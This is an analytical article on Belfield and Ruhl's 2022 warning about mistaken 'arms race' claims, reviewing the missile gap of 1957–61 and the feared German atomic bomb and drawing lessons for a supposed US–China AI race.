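# Belfield and Ruhl on false "arms race" claims and their lessons for AI

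## What Belfield and Ruhl argued in 2022

An arms race is a contest in which two or more states build up weapons or military technology in response to each other. Governments have often defended new weapons by pointing to such a race, and in some cases the rival turned out to be hardly building at all. In July 2022, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl published *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a short article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. They described two episodes in which the United States hurried to build a weapon after misjudging an enemy, and warned that it could misjudge China over artificial intelligence in the same way.

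Belfield was then a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a University of Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. Ruhl worked at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, and had come from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs.

### The argument and its hedges

Belfield and Ruhl begin by noting how common claims of arms races have become. By 2022 people were describing a new space race over anti-satellite weapons, races in hypersonic and cyber weapons, and a race between the United States and China in AI. Such claims can be false, and Belfield and Ruhl give two examples. In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but the United States was well ahead by 1961. In the early 1940s the scientists who pressed for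 an American atomic bomb feared a German one, but by mid-1942 Hitler had decided against an all-out effort to build it.

Acting on these beliefs used resources that the United States could have spent on other war production. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl put more weight on timing, arguing that both programmes brought very destructive weapons into the world sooner than they would otherwise have come. The ICBM left an American president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. The Soviet Union got its own bomb faster because its spies could steal from the American project. According to Belfield and Ruhl, some of the people involved, including Albert Einstein, the physicist Leo Szilard and the missile-era analyst Daniel Ellsberg, later regarded their part as the greatest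 mistake of their lives.

Belfield and Ruhl turn to AI near the end. They suspect that this kind of error is more likely with AI than with older military technologies, because outsiders have trouble verifying what software can do, and they cite the AI expert Missy Cummings on how easily a state could fake progress. They thought warnings of an "AI gap" with China were exaggerated, because the United States and its allies then led in chips, research and talent. They advise policy makers to collect intelligence vigorously on other states' capabilities and intentions, and to assess it soberly, "without being swayed by alarmist voices". They do not propose a treaty, a pause or a cut in military spending.

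Belfield and Ruhl spend a good part of a short piece qualifying their argument, and omitting those qualifications would change it. They call the Chinese Communist Party and Russia very real threats and want the United States to stay prepared against both. They write that some "sprints", meaning crash national programmes, are not mistaken, and that some mistaken ones are neither suboptimal nor dangerous. They say the atomic scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb, given how little they knew in 1942. On AI, they warn against both complacency and panic.

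They also limit their historical claim to saying that fears of a rival's lead "can be overblown and costly". Two cases are enough to establish that, but not that such fears are usually wrong. The advice holds even if most alarms turn out to be justified, because a thorough look at what the rival is doing costs far less than a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### From forum post to article

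The article grew out of *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay Belfield had posted that spring on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, many of whom worry about AI. The essay told the same two stories at greater length, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and Ellsberg's memoir. Belfield explained in a comment that he had other readers in mind, "especially perhaps a machine learning researcher".

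In the essay, Belfield uses "sprint" for programmes whose peak yearly funding reaches about 0.4 percent of GDP, as it did for the Manhattan Project and for Apollo, the programme that put Americans on the Moon. For the United States in 2022, that was about $84 billion a year. He treats the figure as an example of scale more than a strict threshold, and he gives no matching number for the missile programme. The figure still lets him distinguish a sprint from ordinary competition. When a commenter asked whether Germany and the United States had been racing until 1942, he agreed that they had to some extent, but said their spending was too low to count as a sprint. A mistaken sprint is one that a state begins or continues because it wrongly believes a rival is sprinting too.

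Belfield feared that at some point in the next few decades, the people who worry about AI might persuade themselves that an unsafe opponent had a real chance, say more than 10 percent, of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They would then campaign for a national sprint to AGI and join it, although the opponent might not be racing. He found a precedent in Ellsberg's account of the RAND Corporation, the think tank where Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy in the late 1950s. The analysts there believed they were working to save the world, and Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks during his first summer. He and a young colleague did not bother with the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield had heard people around him say the same about pensions.

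He drew three lessons:

- Make sure you are in a race. Nobody should call for a sprint without high confidence that a rival has begun one. Belfield suggested watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, tracking where computing power is and who uses it, following government budgets, and using spies.
- Be careful about secrecy. In both historical cases, he argued, secrecy kept the false belief alive and pushed doubters aside. He accepted that some secrets are necessary. His worry was the secret project whose justification is also secret.
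- Experts should not give up their power easily. A sprint needs scientists to argue for it and then to staff it, and they can refuse at either stage. When a reader asked what this meant in practice, Belfield answered that they should not become advocates merely because a sprint looks inevitable, and that they can leave if the race proves imaginary.

Ruhl was one of the commenters. He liked the essay but thought it relied on hindsight. He also asked when competition over AI would count as "suboptimal" in political scientist Charles Glaser's sense, and mentioned Cummings in another comment. Ruhl later announced the article in a Forum post with nearly the same title (2022). According to that post, he and Belfield got in touch through the Forum, wrote a short opinion piece together and pitched it to an editor at the Bulletin, who accepted it with minor changes.

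The finished piece mentions Glaser and Cummings, who don't appear in Belfield's original, and leaves out AGI and the comparison with RAND. Belfield's judgment that the atomic scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" becomes "surely right". Of the original lessons, only the one about checking is still given as advice. Secrecy is now just a detail of the missile story, in which officials hid the true state of Soviet forces for years. The lesson about the power of experts is reduced to a warning that today's experts could repeat their predecessors' errors.

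Cutting those two lessons is sensible for an article aimed at policy makers, but they were the ones that dealt with stopping a sprint that has already begun. In his reply to Ruhl, Belfield observed that accurate information did arrive, in 1944 about Germany and in 1961 about the Soviet Union, but the build-ups continued anyway. Better intelligence can keep a government from starting a mistaken sprint, but as he conceded to another reader, stopping one is harder.

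### Suboptimal arming and the security dilemma

Scholars had long disagreed about whether arms build-ups make a state safer by deterring its enemies or less safe by alarming them. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asked instead whether a build-up is the best way for a particular state, in its situation, to protect itself and its other vital interests. If it is, arming is rational, even if it provokes a war. A build-up that fits the situation badly, which Glaser calls suboptimal, lowers the state's own security and makes war unnecessarily likely.

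Restraint can also fail the test. Thomas Pankratz, in a German-language review for Austria's defence ministry, notes that in Glaser's view a state endangers its own security if it fails to arm when its situation demands it. Glaser applied the test to the German navy and army before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. He found that nearly all the states had armed against their own interest. Pankratz was not sure that such history can yield instructions for the present, and his doubt is also relevant to Belfield and Ruhl's argument.

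States arm badly partly because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure and provoke a response. Robert Jervis gave a classic account of it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which Belfield cites. With no world government to protect them, states must look after themselves. In *Why I Don't Study Arms Races*, the political scientist Steve Saideman explains that when one state adds weapons, its neighbours worry about how it might use them and add their own, and the first state may end up worse off.

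Two invented countries, Arden and Brill, face each other across a strait with ten missile batteries each. Arden adds ten more, purely for protection. Brill cannot be sure they are only for protection, so it adds ten too. Arden has paid for ten more batteries and now faces twenty instead of ten.

In a second version of the story, Brill has no plans to buy anything, but Arden's spies report a large order and Arden mistakenly buys ten batteries to keep up. If Brill responds, the two are in a self-fulfilling race, one that did not exist when someone proclaimed it but that the response to the claim helped to start. Belfield and Ruhl do not use that phrase, and they focus on a simpler harm, in which one country speeds up by itself and the weapon arrives early. Belfield did suggest that mistaken races are a subset of the security dilemma. They fit that category only loosely, because each side in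 a security dilemma reacts to something the other has done, while a mistaken sprint begins with a reaction to something imaginary.

A country can arm suboptimally even when its beliefs about a rival are correct. Arden could count Brill's batteries accurately and still buy bombers fit for a surprise attack, when sea mines would have guarded its coast without alarming anyone. Or Arden could believe the false report and buy the mines, but then need them anyway against a third country, so that its security did not suffer from the mistake. Belfield and Ruhl allow for this second case when they say that not every mistaken sprint is suboptimal.

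Belfield and Ruhl quote Glaser's phrase about a build-up "poorly matched to its security environment" but leave unsettled whether it means the environment as it was or as leaders could have known it. On the first reading, the Manhattan Project looks suboptimal from 1942. On the second, it was rational at the start and became doubtful only when better information came in. They call the project mistaken and its advocates right, which fits the second reading, but they never say which of their cases they consider suboptimal.

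A government can also be wrong about what a rival wants. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter greedy states with military strength and shows of resolve, but with insecure states the same measures run into the security dilemma. A government could not tell which kind it faces from an accurate count of missiles or computer chips alone. This is a reason to take seriously Belfield and Ruhl's advice to study a rival's intentions as well as its capabilities.

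### Later use

Two widely read essays on AI link to Belfield's post without naming him. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the assumption that AI developers are in an arms race at all. One of her simple games shows why it matters what a player believes about the other side. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs everyone ten units. If disaster does not strike, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The expected results for one player are these:

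| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **Player does not build** | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the rival, so a mistaken belief that the rival is building can be self-fulfilling. A player who holds it builds and gets −1, instead of the 0 from not building. The rival then does better to build too, getting −6 instead of −10, and both end up with −6.

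Grace says she made up the numbers, and the result depends on them. With her other figures held fixed, copying the rival is best only when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range, a player does better by building regardless of what the rival does, so intelligence about the rival makes no difference. Above it, nobody should build. The lower limit exists only because a player who builds alone profits by seizing the other's goods. A state that wanted only safety would lose by building alone at any level of risk, so Belfield's question of whether the rival is really racing would matter to it over a much wider range.

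A US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. This was close to what Belfield had feared, although the call came from a government body and not from AI safety researchers. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded in his newsletter Obsolete with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), in which he compared the call to the missile gap and objected that the commission had offered no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. In a reply that Lovely reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the race would be self-fulfilling, because an American rush to AGI would show other countries that it could be done and give them a reason to start.

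Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West cite the Bulletin article in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) as one of seven critiques of the AI arms race and its effects. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations use both a supposed race with China and speculation about threats to human existence to excuse lower safety standards for military AI than engineers have long demanded of other critical systems. Belfield and Ruhl did not discuss safety standards. Their article also does not obviously support the rest of the argument, since Belfield worked at an institute devoted to existential risk and wrote his original essay because he took the danger from AGI seriously.

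## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The first American ICBM test had failed that June, and the United States did not fly one over its full range until November 1958. On 7 November 1957 a committee under Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower in a secret report that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Five days later the US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. The expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

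The agencies had no solid evidence for the figure of 500 missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces it to an earlier false alarm, the "bomber gap", in an account that Bird and Bird reprint in the CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In the mid-1950s, Air Force intelligence had forecast about 500 Soviet long-range bombers. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and concluded that the factory was building them in batches of five, half the assumed rate. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast, but Air Force intelligence applied the same number to missiles.

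### Alarm and secrecy

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, saw that this did not fit the forecast, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. He concluded that the CIA had miscounted, and in August he told its director, Allen Dulles. Dulles ordered a check, which found no evidence that Lanphier was right. Over the following months Dulles and his staff came to believe that the forecast was wrong instead, but they lacked the data to make a better one.

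Ellsberg first worked at RAND that summer. In memoir passages that Belfield quotes in *Are you really in a race?*, he calls that summer the high point of the secret predictions. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. His colleagues at RAND worried less about who had more missiles than about whether a surprise attack could destroy the Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers at their bases. If it could, the United States could not retaliate, and so could not deter an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's studies of the problem, made this argument publicly in January 1959 in the article "The Delicate Balance of Terror".

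Secrecy kept the RAND analysts from learning that the forecasts were in dispute. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving contractors its National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which set out the US intelligence agencies' agreed judgments, with dissents in footnotes. RAND then had to rely on the Air Force's figures, which were higher than everyone else's. Its analysts also tested their conclusions against smaller Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles, and thought this more than cautious. Kaplan points out that they could not have known that some agencies were predicting only 50.

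In Congress, Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, got his figures from Air Force sources and told Eisenhower that his intelligence chiefs were misleading him. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. He also had photographs from the U-2, a spy plane secretly flying over the Soviet Union. He could not mention the plane or the photographs, so his denials sounded complacent.

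This supports Belfield's point that secrecy helped keep the false belief alive. But Soviet secrecy mattered at least as much as American secrecy, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed a lead. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The advice to ignore alarmist voices is harder to follow when the rival's own leader says his country is ahead.

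### The estimates and the figure of four

In August 1959 a panel of outside experts told the CIA that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The panel had expected between 30 and 40 tests by then, and there had been 25. The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, adopted this view in February 1960. (The State Department's Office of the Historian has since published it, along with the estimates of September 1961 and October 1963.) The agencies agreed that Moscow had no crash programme, but they still expected a large force, and over the next eighteen months they disagreed more and more about its size. These were their figures for the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1961, counted in most cases as launchers ready to fire:

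| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or majority | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 140 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | About 50 | Between the other two | About 200 |
| June 1961 | No more than a few | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |

The true number was four. Belfield and Ruhl mention the Army and Navy as dissenters whom officials sidelined, but in August 1960 those services' estimates were also too high, by a factor of about twelve. They were right only in June 1961, three months before most of the others lowered their estimates. Officials also had reason to discount them, because a small Soviet force would have weakened the Air Force's case for thousands of missiles and left more money for the Army and Navy. The Air Force had a similar interest in a large Soviet force.

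The analysts' main problem was a lack of intelligence on Soviet missile deployment. In May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected missile base in northern Russia, and the flights stopped. In a June paper the following year, the CIA (1961) explained that large missiles were new to both countries, so American experience was only a limited guide to what the Soviet Union would do. In its estimate of the same month, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA acknowledged that it could not confirm the location of a single launcher outside the test range. It based its figure of 50 to 100 launchers on its sense of the programme's tempo and a judgment about how much it had probably missed.

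CIA analysts had worked out from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of such an effort. A sober reading of that lack of evidence might have brought the estimates down earlier, though it could not have ruled out sites in the large areas that no plane had photographed.

New intelligence sources settled the question of the missile gap. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. That summer's satellite photographs showed that many suspected launch sites were not launch sites. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force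 to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article gets one detail wrong when it repeats Ellsberg's statement that the 1961 estimate counted "exactly four ICBMs". Belfield's Forum post links the discovery to the June estimate, but in that estimate the majority still thought the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the roughly forty that Ellsberg gives for the United States. The September estimate doesn't give a count of four either, and the number comes from later analysis. In October 1963 the agencies reported in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* that Moscow had deployed only four launchers for its first ICBM, all at one site. The table of actual launchers in Bird and Bird also gives four for mid-1960 and mid-1961.

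The correction makes little difference to the argument. The United States still led, with 40 missiles against 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, though its lead was between 1.6 and 4 to 1 rather than the ten to one that Ellsberg remembered. Only the Air Force's estimate of 50 would have put the Soviet Union ahead, and 50 was still far fewer than a disarming attack required. In February 1960 the agencies had calculated that Moscow would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be very sure of severely damaging SAC's bases.

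Belfield and Ruhl's complaint about official secrecy fits the late 1950s better than what followed. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in the Washington Post that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave a speech that let the Soviet government know the United States had seen through its bluff. Ellsberg had helped to shape the speech.

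### What Moscow was doing

Ellsberg thought that if the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles after 1957 and chose not to, Khrushchev had deliberately given up his one chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States. In his view, this "virtually demolished" the premise that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest as Hitler had been.

Intelligence analysts gave a more ordinary explanation in the September 1961 estimate. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. The analysts believed that in about 1958 Moscow had decided to field only a few and press on with a smaller successor, which would probably be ready in the second half of 1962. They still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. They also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most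 of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

Much of this proved correct. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Penkovsky had also warned that there would eventually be many missiles.

Ellsberg was right that Moscow had passed up a crash effort when one might have succeeded. A government preparing a surprise attack on the United States is unlikely to have waited four years for a more practical missile. But a patient government that was short of money and more concerned with Europe could also have waited, so the delay does not show that Moscow was peaceful. Two years later the agencies admitted that they still had difficulty understanding why Moscow had built such a large force against European targets. The missile count showed that the fear of an imminent first strike was mistaken, but it did not establish what the Soviets' long-term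 aims were.

### Whether the alarm started a real race

Belfield guessed that the missile gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by around five years, because the Soviet Union took that long to begin its own build-up. This is too much for the invention itself. Fear of a gap cannot have started the Atlas programme, because American engineers had tried to fly the missile before the Soviet announcement of August 1957. The guess is closer for deployment. The United States put its first ICBM unit into service in 1959 and the Soviet build-up began in 1962, so waiting to match it would have delayed American deployment by about three years.

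Belfield and Ruhl say the American missile programme hastened the danger of a president having only minutes to respond to a warning. That danger comes from Soviet, and now Russian, missiles, so the American programme could have hastened it only by making Moscow build sooner or build more. Belfield and Ruhl's claim about harm therefore depends on the missile gap having been, at least in part, a self-fulfilling race.

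The American build-up was large. After Sputnik, the government started or sped up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. In March 1961, before the intelligence had changed, President Kennedy raised the planned fleet of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and expanded the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. The government did not reverse any of this after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titans and 41 Polaris submarines carrying a total of 656 missiles.

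Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that period, explained the decision in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could have built many more, and nobody knew whether it would, so the United States had built first as insurance. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so many. He thought Moscow had then reacted to the American build-up, and that action and reaction drove the arms race. If McNamara was right about his own motives, an accurate count in 1961 was not enough to stop the build-up, because by then he was worried about missiles the Soviet Union had not yet built.

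Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had done much to spread the original alarm, attacked this account in 1974. He compared American officials' forecasts from the 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most of the forecasts were too low. Exaggerated fears could hardly have driven the race if officials were usually underestimating their rival. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, fully accepts this argument in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (2020), and thinks Wohlstetter demonstrated that the United States did not instigate a race. But the comparison begins after the missile gap had closed, so it cannot show whether the mistake of 1957 to 1961 had already started the American build-up.

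Others doubted the action-reaction model even before McNamara's critics went public. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe examined it in a classified RAND study in the late 1960s, amid concern that it had led to badly flawed American policy. The dispute has returned now that China is adding warheads while the United States and Russia modernise theirs. In *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity*, Kroenig (2022) calls the expectation of a three-way race conventional wisdom and asks what evidence there is for an action-reaction cycle.

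The missile gap probably made the later arms race bigger and faster, but it is unlikely to have created it. Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs before it could have seen most of the American build-up, so it would have become a serious missile power even without it. It ended the 1960s with more than a thousand. In the introduction to *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the CIA's historians write that American analysts had failed to recognise what Soviet leaders would sacrifice "to match or exceed" American missile deployments, which suggests that the American total had become a target. The historians also point to a domestic cause. Khrushchev had held military spending roughly steady, and the colleagues who overthrew him in 1964 tried to end that restraint.

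### Errors in the other direction

The agencies had learned from the missile gap, but they then underestimated Soviet forces. In October 1963 they judged that the Soviet Union did not appear to be trying to match the United States in numbers of missiles and bombers. They thought large crash programmes unlikely and forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1969. Around the end of the decade the Soviet force passed the American total of 1,054. The CIA's historians find that the underestimates of the 1960s were about as large, in launchers, as the overestimates of the 1950s, but much smaller as a share of the Soviet force, because that force had grown so much.

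An article about the 1960s could therefore use the same agencies and the same weapon to warn against complacency. A commenter named Stefan raised a similar objection to Belfield's post. He noted that both of its main cases support one view, while Belfield mentions contrary cases only briefly and draws no lesson from them. In one of those cases, the United States underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Stefan thought it would be better to survey all the relevant cases and see whether people generally overestimate their enemies.

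Belfield also listed other possible cases of a mistaken sprint, not all of them American. One was the bomber gap, during which the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. Another was the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s, the largest in history. By his account, the Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty banning such weapons partly because it assumed that the United States would cheat too, although President Nixon had shut down the American programme.

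In his reply to Stefan, Belfield conceded most of the objection. He agreed that two stories drawn mainly from two books would be quite inadequate evidence of an overall pattern, and that critics could fault him for choosing cases by their outcome. He had meant to offer a cautionary tale, so that people who feel pressed to back a sprint would stop and ask whether they were in Ellsberg's position. He also thought there were reasons to expect overestimates, such as the interest armed forces and arms makers have in exaggerating threats, but he considered it an open question which error is more common and hoped someone would study it.

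## The German atomic bomb that was never built

In Berlin in the winter of 1938–39, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus, and physicists in several countries soon realised that the process might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet so that Hitler's scientists would not get it. On 2 August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning of "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" and hinting that Germany might be working on them. Szilard most likely wrote the letter, according to the notes in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

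Roosevelt set up a committee, but the United States did little for two years. The main advance came in Britain, where the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out the principle of a bomb in a few days in early 1940. The bomb required nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and a chain reaction carried by fast neutrons. British scientists then pressed the Americans to act. Roosevelt approved a serious programme on 9 October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942.

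### Who decided against a German bomb

Belfield and Ruhl write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Hitler decided against a sprint to build a bomb in June 1942. Historians of the German programme describe a more gradual process, in which the army acted first. Army Ordnance, the army's weapons development office, took over Berlin's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics when the war began. In December 1939 the physicist Werner Heisenberg reported to Army Ordnance that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive far stronger than any other. In 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed out that a reactor could produce a second bomb material, now known as plutonium.

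The office did not ask for a timetable until 5 December 1941, when the German advance in Russia had stalled, as Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, recounts. It concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons, and handed the research to a civilian council. On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg addressed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. He said that a reactor might one day lead to explosives a million times as powerful as existing ones, but that much scientific work remained and heavy water, which his reactor design needed, was scarce. Speer went on supporting the research. But he came away convinced that a bomb was futile and started the V-2 rocket programme instead, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

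Belfield and Ruhl date Speer's decision to the right month, but they attribute it to Hitler and leave out the army's withdrawal some months earlier. Their main claim still holds, since Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the whole war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

Historians still disagree about whether German scientists tried to build a bomb. In 1990 Walker called their work a nuclear weapons programme whose members knew what they were doing. Popp and colleagues reply that a bomb programme never started, because nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, as Frisch and Peierls had in Britain. Walker also considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. Reed (2025) rejects this in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, because British and American reports had by then covered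 critical mass, triggering and the practical engineering. On either view, Germany never attempted the industrial effort that would have made its work a sprint.

Germany may have missed its chance to build a bomb well before 1942. Popp and colleagues compared German resources with what the Manhattan Project used, and found that a uranium bomb was out of reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if an aggressive project had begun by about the middle of 1940, though even then success was unlikely. Germany had just defeated France then and saw no need for a new weapon.

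The German scientists also used the fear of a rival. They needed to show that their work mattered, partly to avoid military service at the front, and Heisenberg argued that Germany should continue because the Americans were probably working on the same thing. He was right about the Americans, but his argument brought in only research money, not a crash programme. The United States did launch a crash programme, although its German rival had hardly started.

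### What the Allies could have known

Some of the evidence was in scientific journals. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied the German journals in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". He and Klaus Fuchs were also fairly calm in a survey they wrote in August 1942. Soviet scientists inferred from Heisenberg's edited book on cosmic rays that Germany was not working on a bomb. American journals, by contrast, had stopped publishing papers on fission in mid-1940. Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, which would have given the right answer about both countries.

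It would not have given certainty. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, examined a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that the ignorance it showed might be "deliberate" or "feigned". The Allies also had real grounds for alarm. According to HistoryNet, German scientists had begun uranium research two years before the Americans, and Germany had quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied attacks. Paul Rosbaud, a spy for Britain, may have reported in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* acknowledges that the documentation is thin.

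The United States was also poorly equipped for the kind of assessment Belfield and Ruhl recommend. Scientific intelligence was a product of the Second World War and the atomic bomb, as Houghton explains in a University of Maryland dissertation. The Manhattan Project eventually created the Alsos Mission to do this work, and the mission followed the advancing armies through Europe. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers captured in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

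### Hindsight and the value of information

Ruhl mainly objected that Belfield's original post, *Are you really in a race?*, did not consider what would have happened if the scientists' fears had been correct. A murderous totalitarian state might have got nuclear weapons first and become a permanent regional or even global power. Ruhl argued that scepticism is not obviously the right response to this much uncertainty, and that a government should weigh the possible outcomes. On that basis, he thought the American decision was correct.

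Belfield agreed that starting the project was defensible, but replied that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would still have been useful, and that the work continued after the truth came out in 1944. In their joint article, Belfield and Ruhl combine their views, writing that the scientists were right to press for a bomb given what they knew, and that better intelligence could have reduced the need for one. These claims are compatible because a decision can be sensible on the available evidence and still rest on a false belief.

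As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a state loses 5 units if it sprints when its rival does not, and 100 if the rival gains a monopoly. Suppose also that sprinting fully prevents the monopoly. If *p* is the chance that the rival is sprinting, the state's expected loss is 100*p* if it stays out and 5(1 − *p*) if it sprints. Sprinting has the lower expected loss when 100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 4.8 percent.

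| Chance that the rival is sprinting | Expected loss from sprinting | Expected loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.5 | 10 |
| 2 percent | 4.9 | 2 |

The state should sprint even if the chance that its rival is sprinting is only 10 percent. If intelligence then lowers that chance to 2 percent, the state should stop. Ruhl's point and Belfield's therefore both hold. At 10 percent, knowing before it starts whether the rival is sprinting would be worth up to 4.5 units to the state, nearly as much as a needless sprint would waste.

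The result depends heavily on how much harm a needless sprint does. Belfield and Ruhl's main complaint is that nuclear weapons arrived early, and if counting that raises the harm from 5 units to 50, sprinting makes sense only when *p* is above one third. The example also favours sprinting by assuming that it always works, when a rival with a long head start might still finish first. Fredrik Lundberg, commenting on the Bulletin article, pointed out that the Allies could also defend themselves by sabotaging the German programme, as they did in Norway, or by winning the war before it produced a bomb.

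The Manhattan Project also could not deter Hitler while it was under way, because a weapon cannot deter a government that does not know about it. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes that much of the project's secrecy was meant to keep Germany from learning about it. The project was insurance against Germany that would work only once there was a bomb to reveal.

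### Why the project continued

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's explanation that the goal shifted gradually from deterring Germany to striking first, with Japan as the target. The project is therefore an awkward example of a mistaken sprint. The term fits its start, but by 1945 the American government wanted the bomb for other reasons, and more accurate information about Germany would not have changed that.

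The project had also become enormous, with about 125,000 workers at its peak in mid-1944. Popp and colleagues think that by then its cost and momentum had ruled out stopping. This was partly inertia, but a state can have good reason to finish a project it would not start. In the illustration, a state that has already spent 4 of the 5 units needs only 1 more to finish, so it should continue if *p* is above about 1 percent. At 2 percent, then, it should finish the project even though it should not have started it. This reasoning fails if most of the harm comes from the weapon's existence, as Belfield and Ruhl believe, because stopping late would still avoid that harm.

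Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, left the project after learning that the Germans had abandoned theirs. He had doubted for some time that the Germans could be ahead but, as quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, "could not be sure" that they would not find a shortcut. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. The news about the German project reached him late that year, and he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

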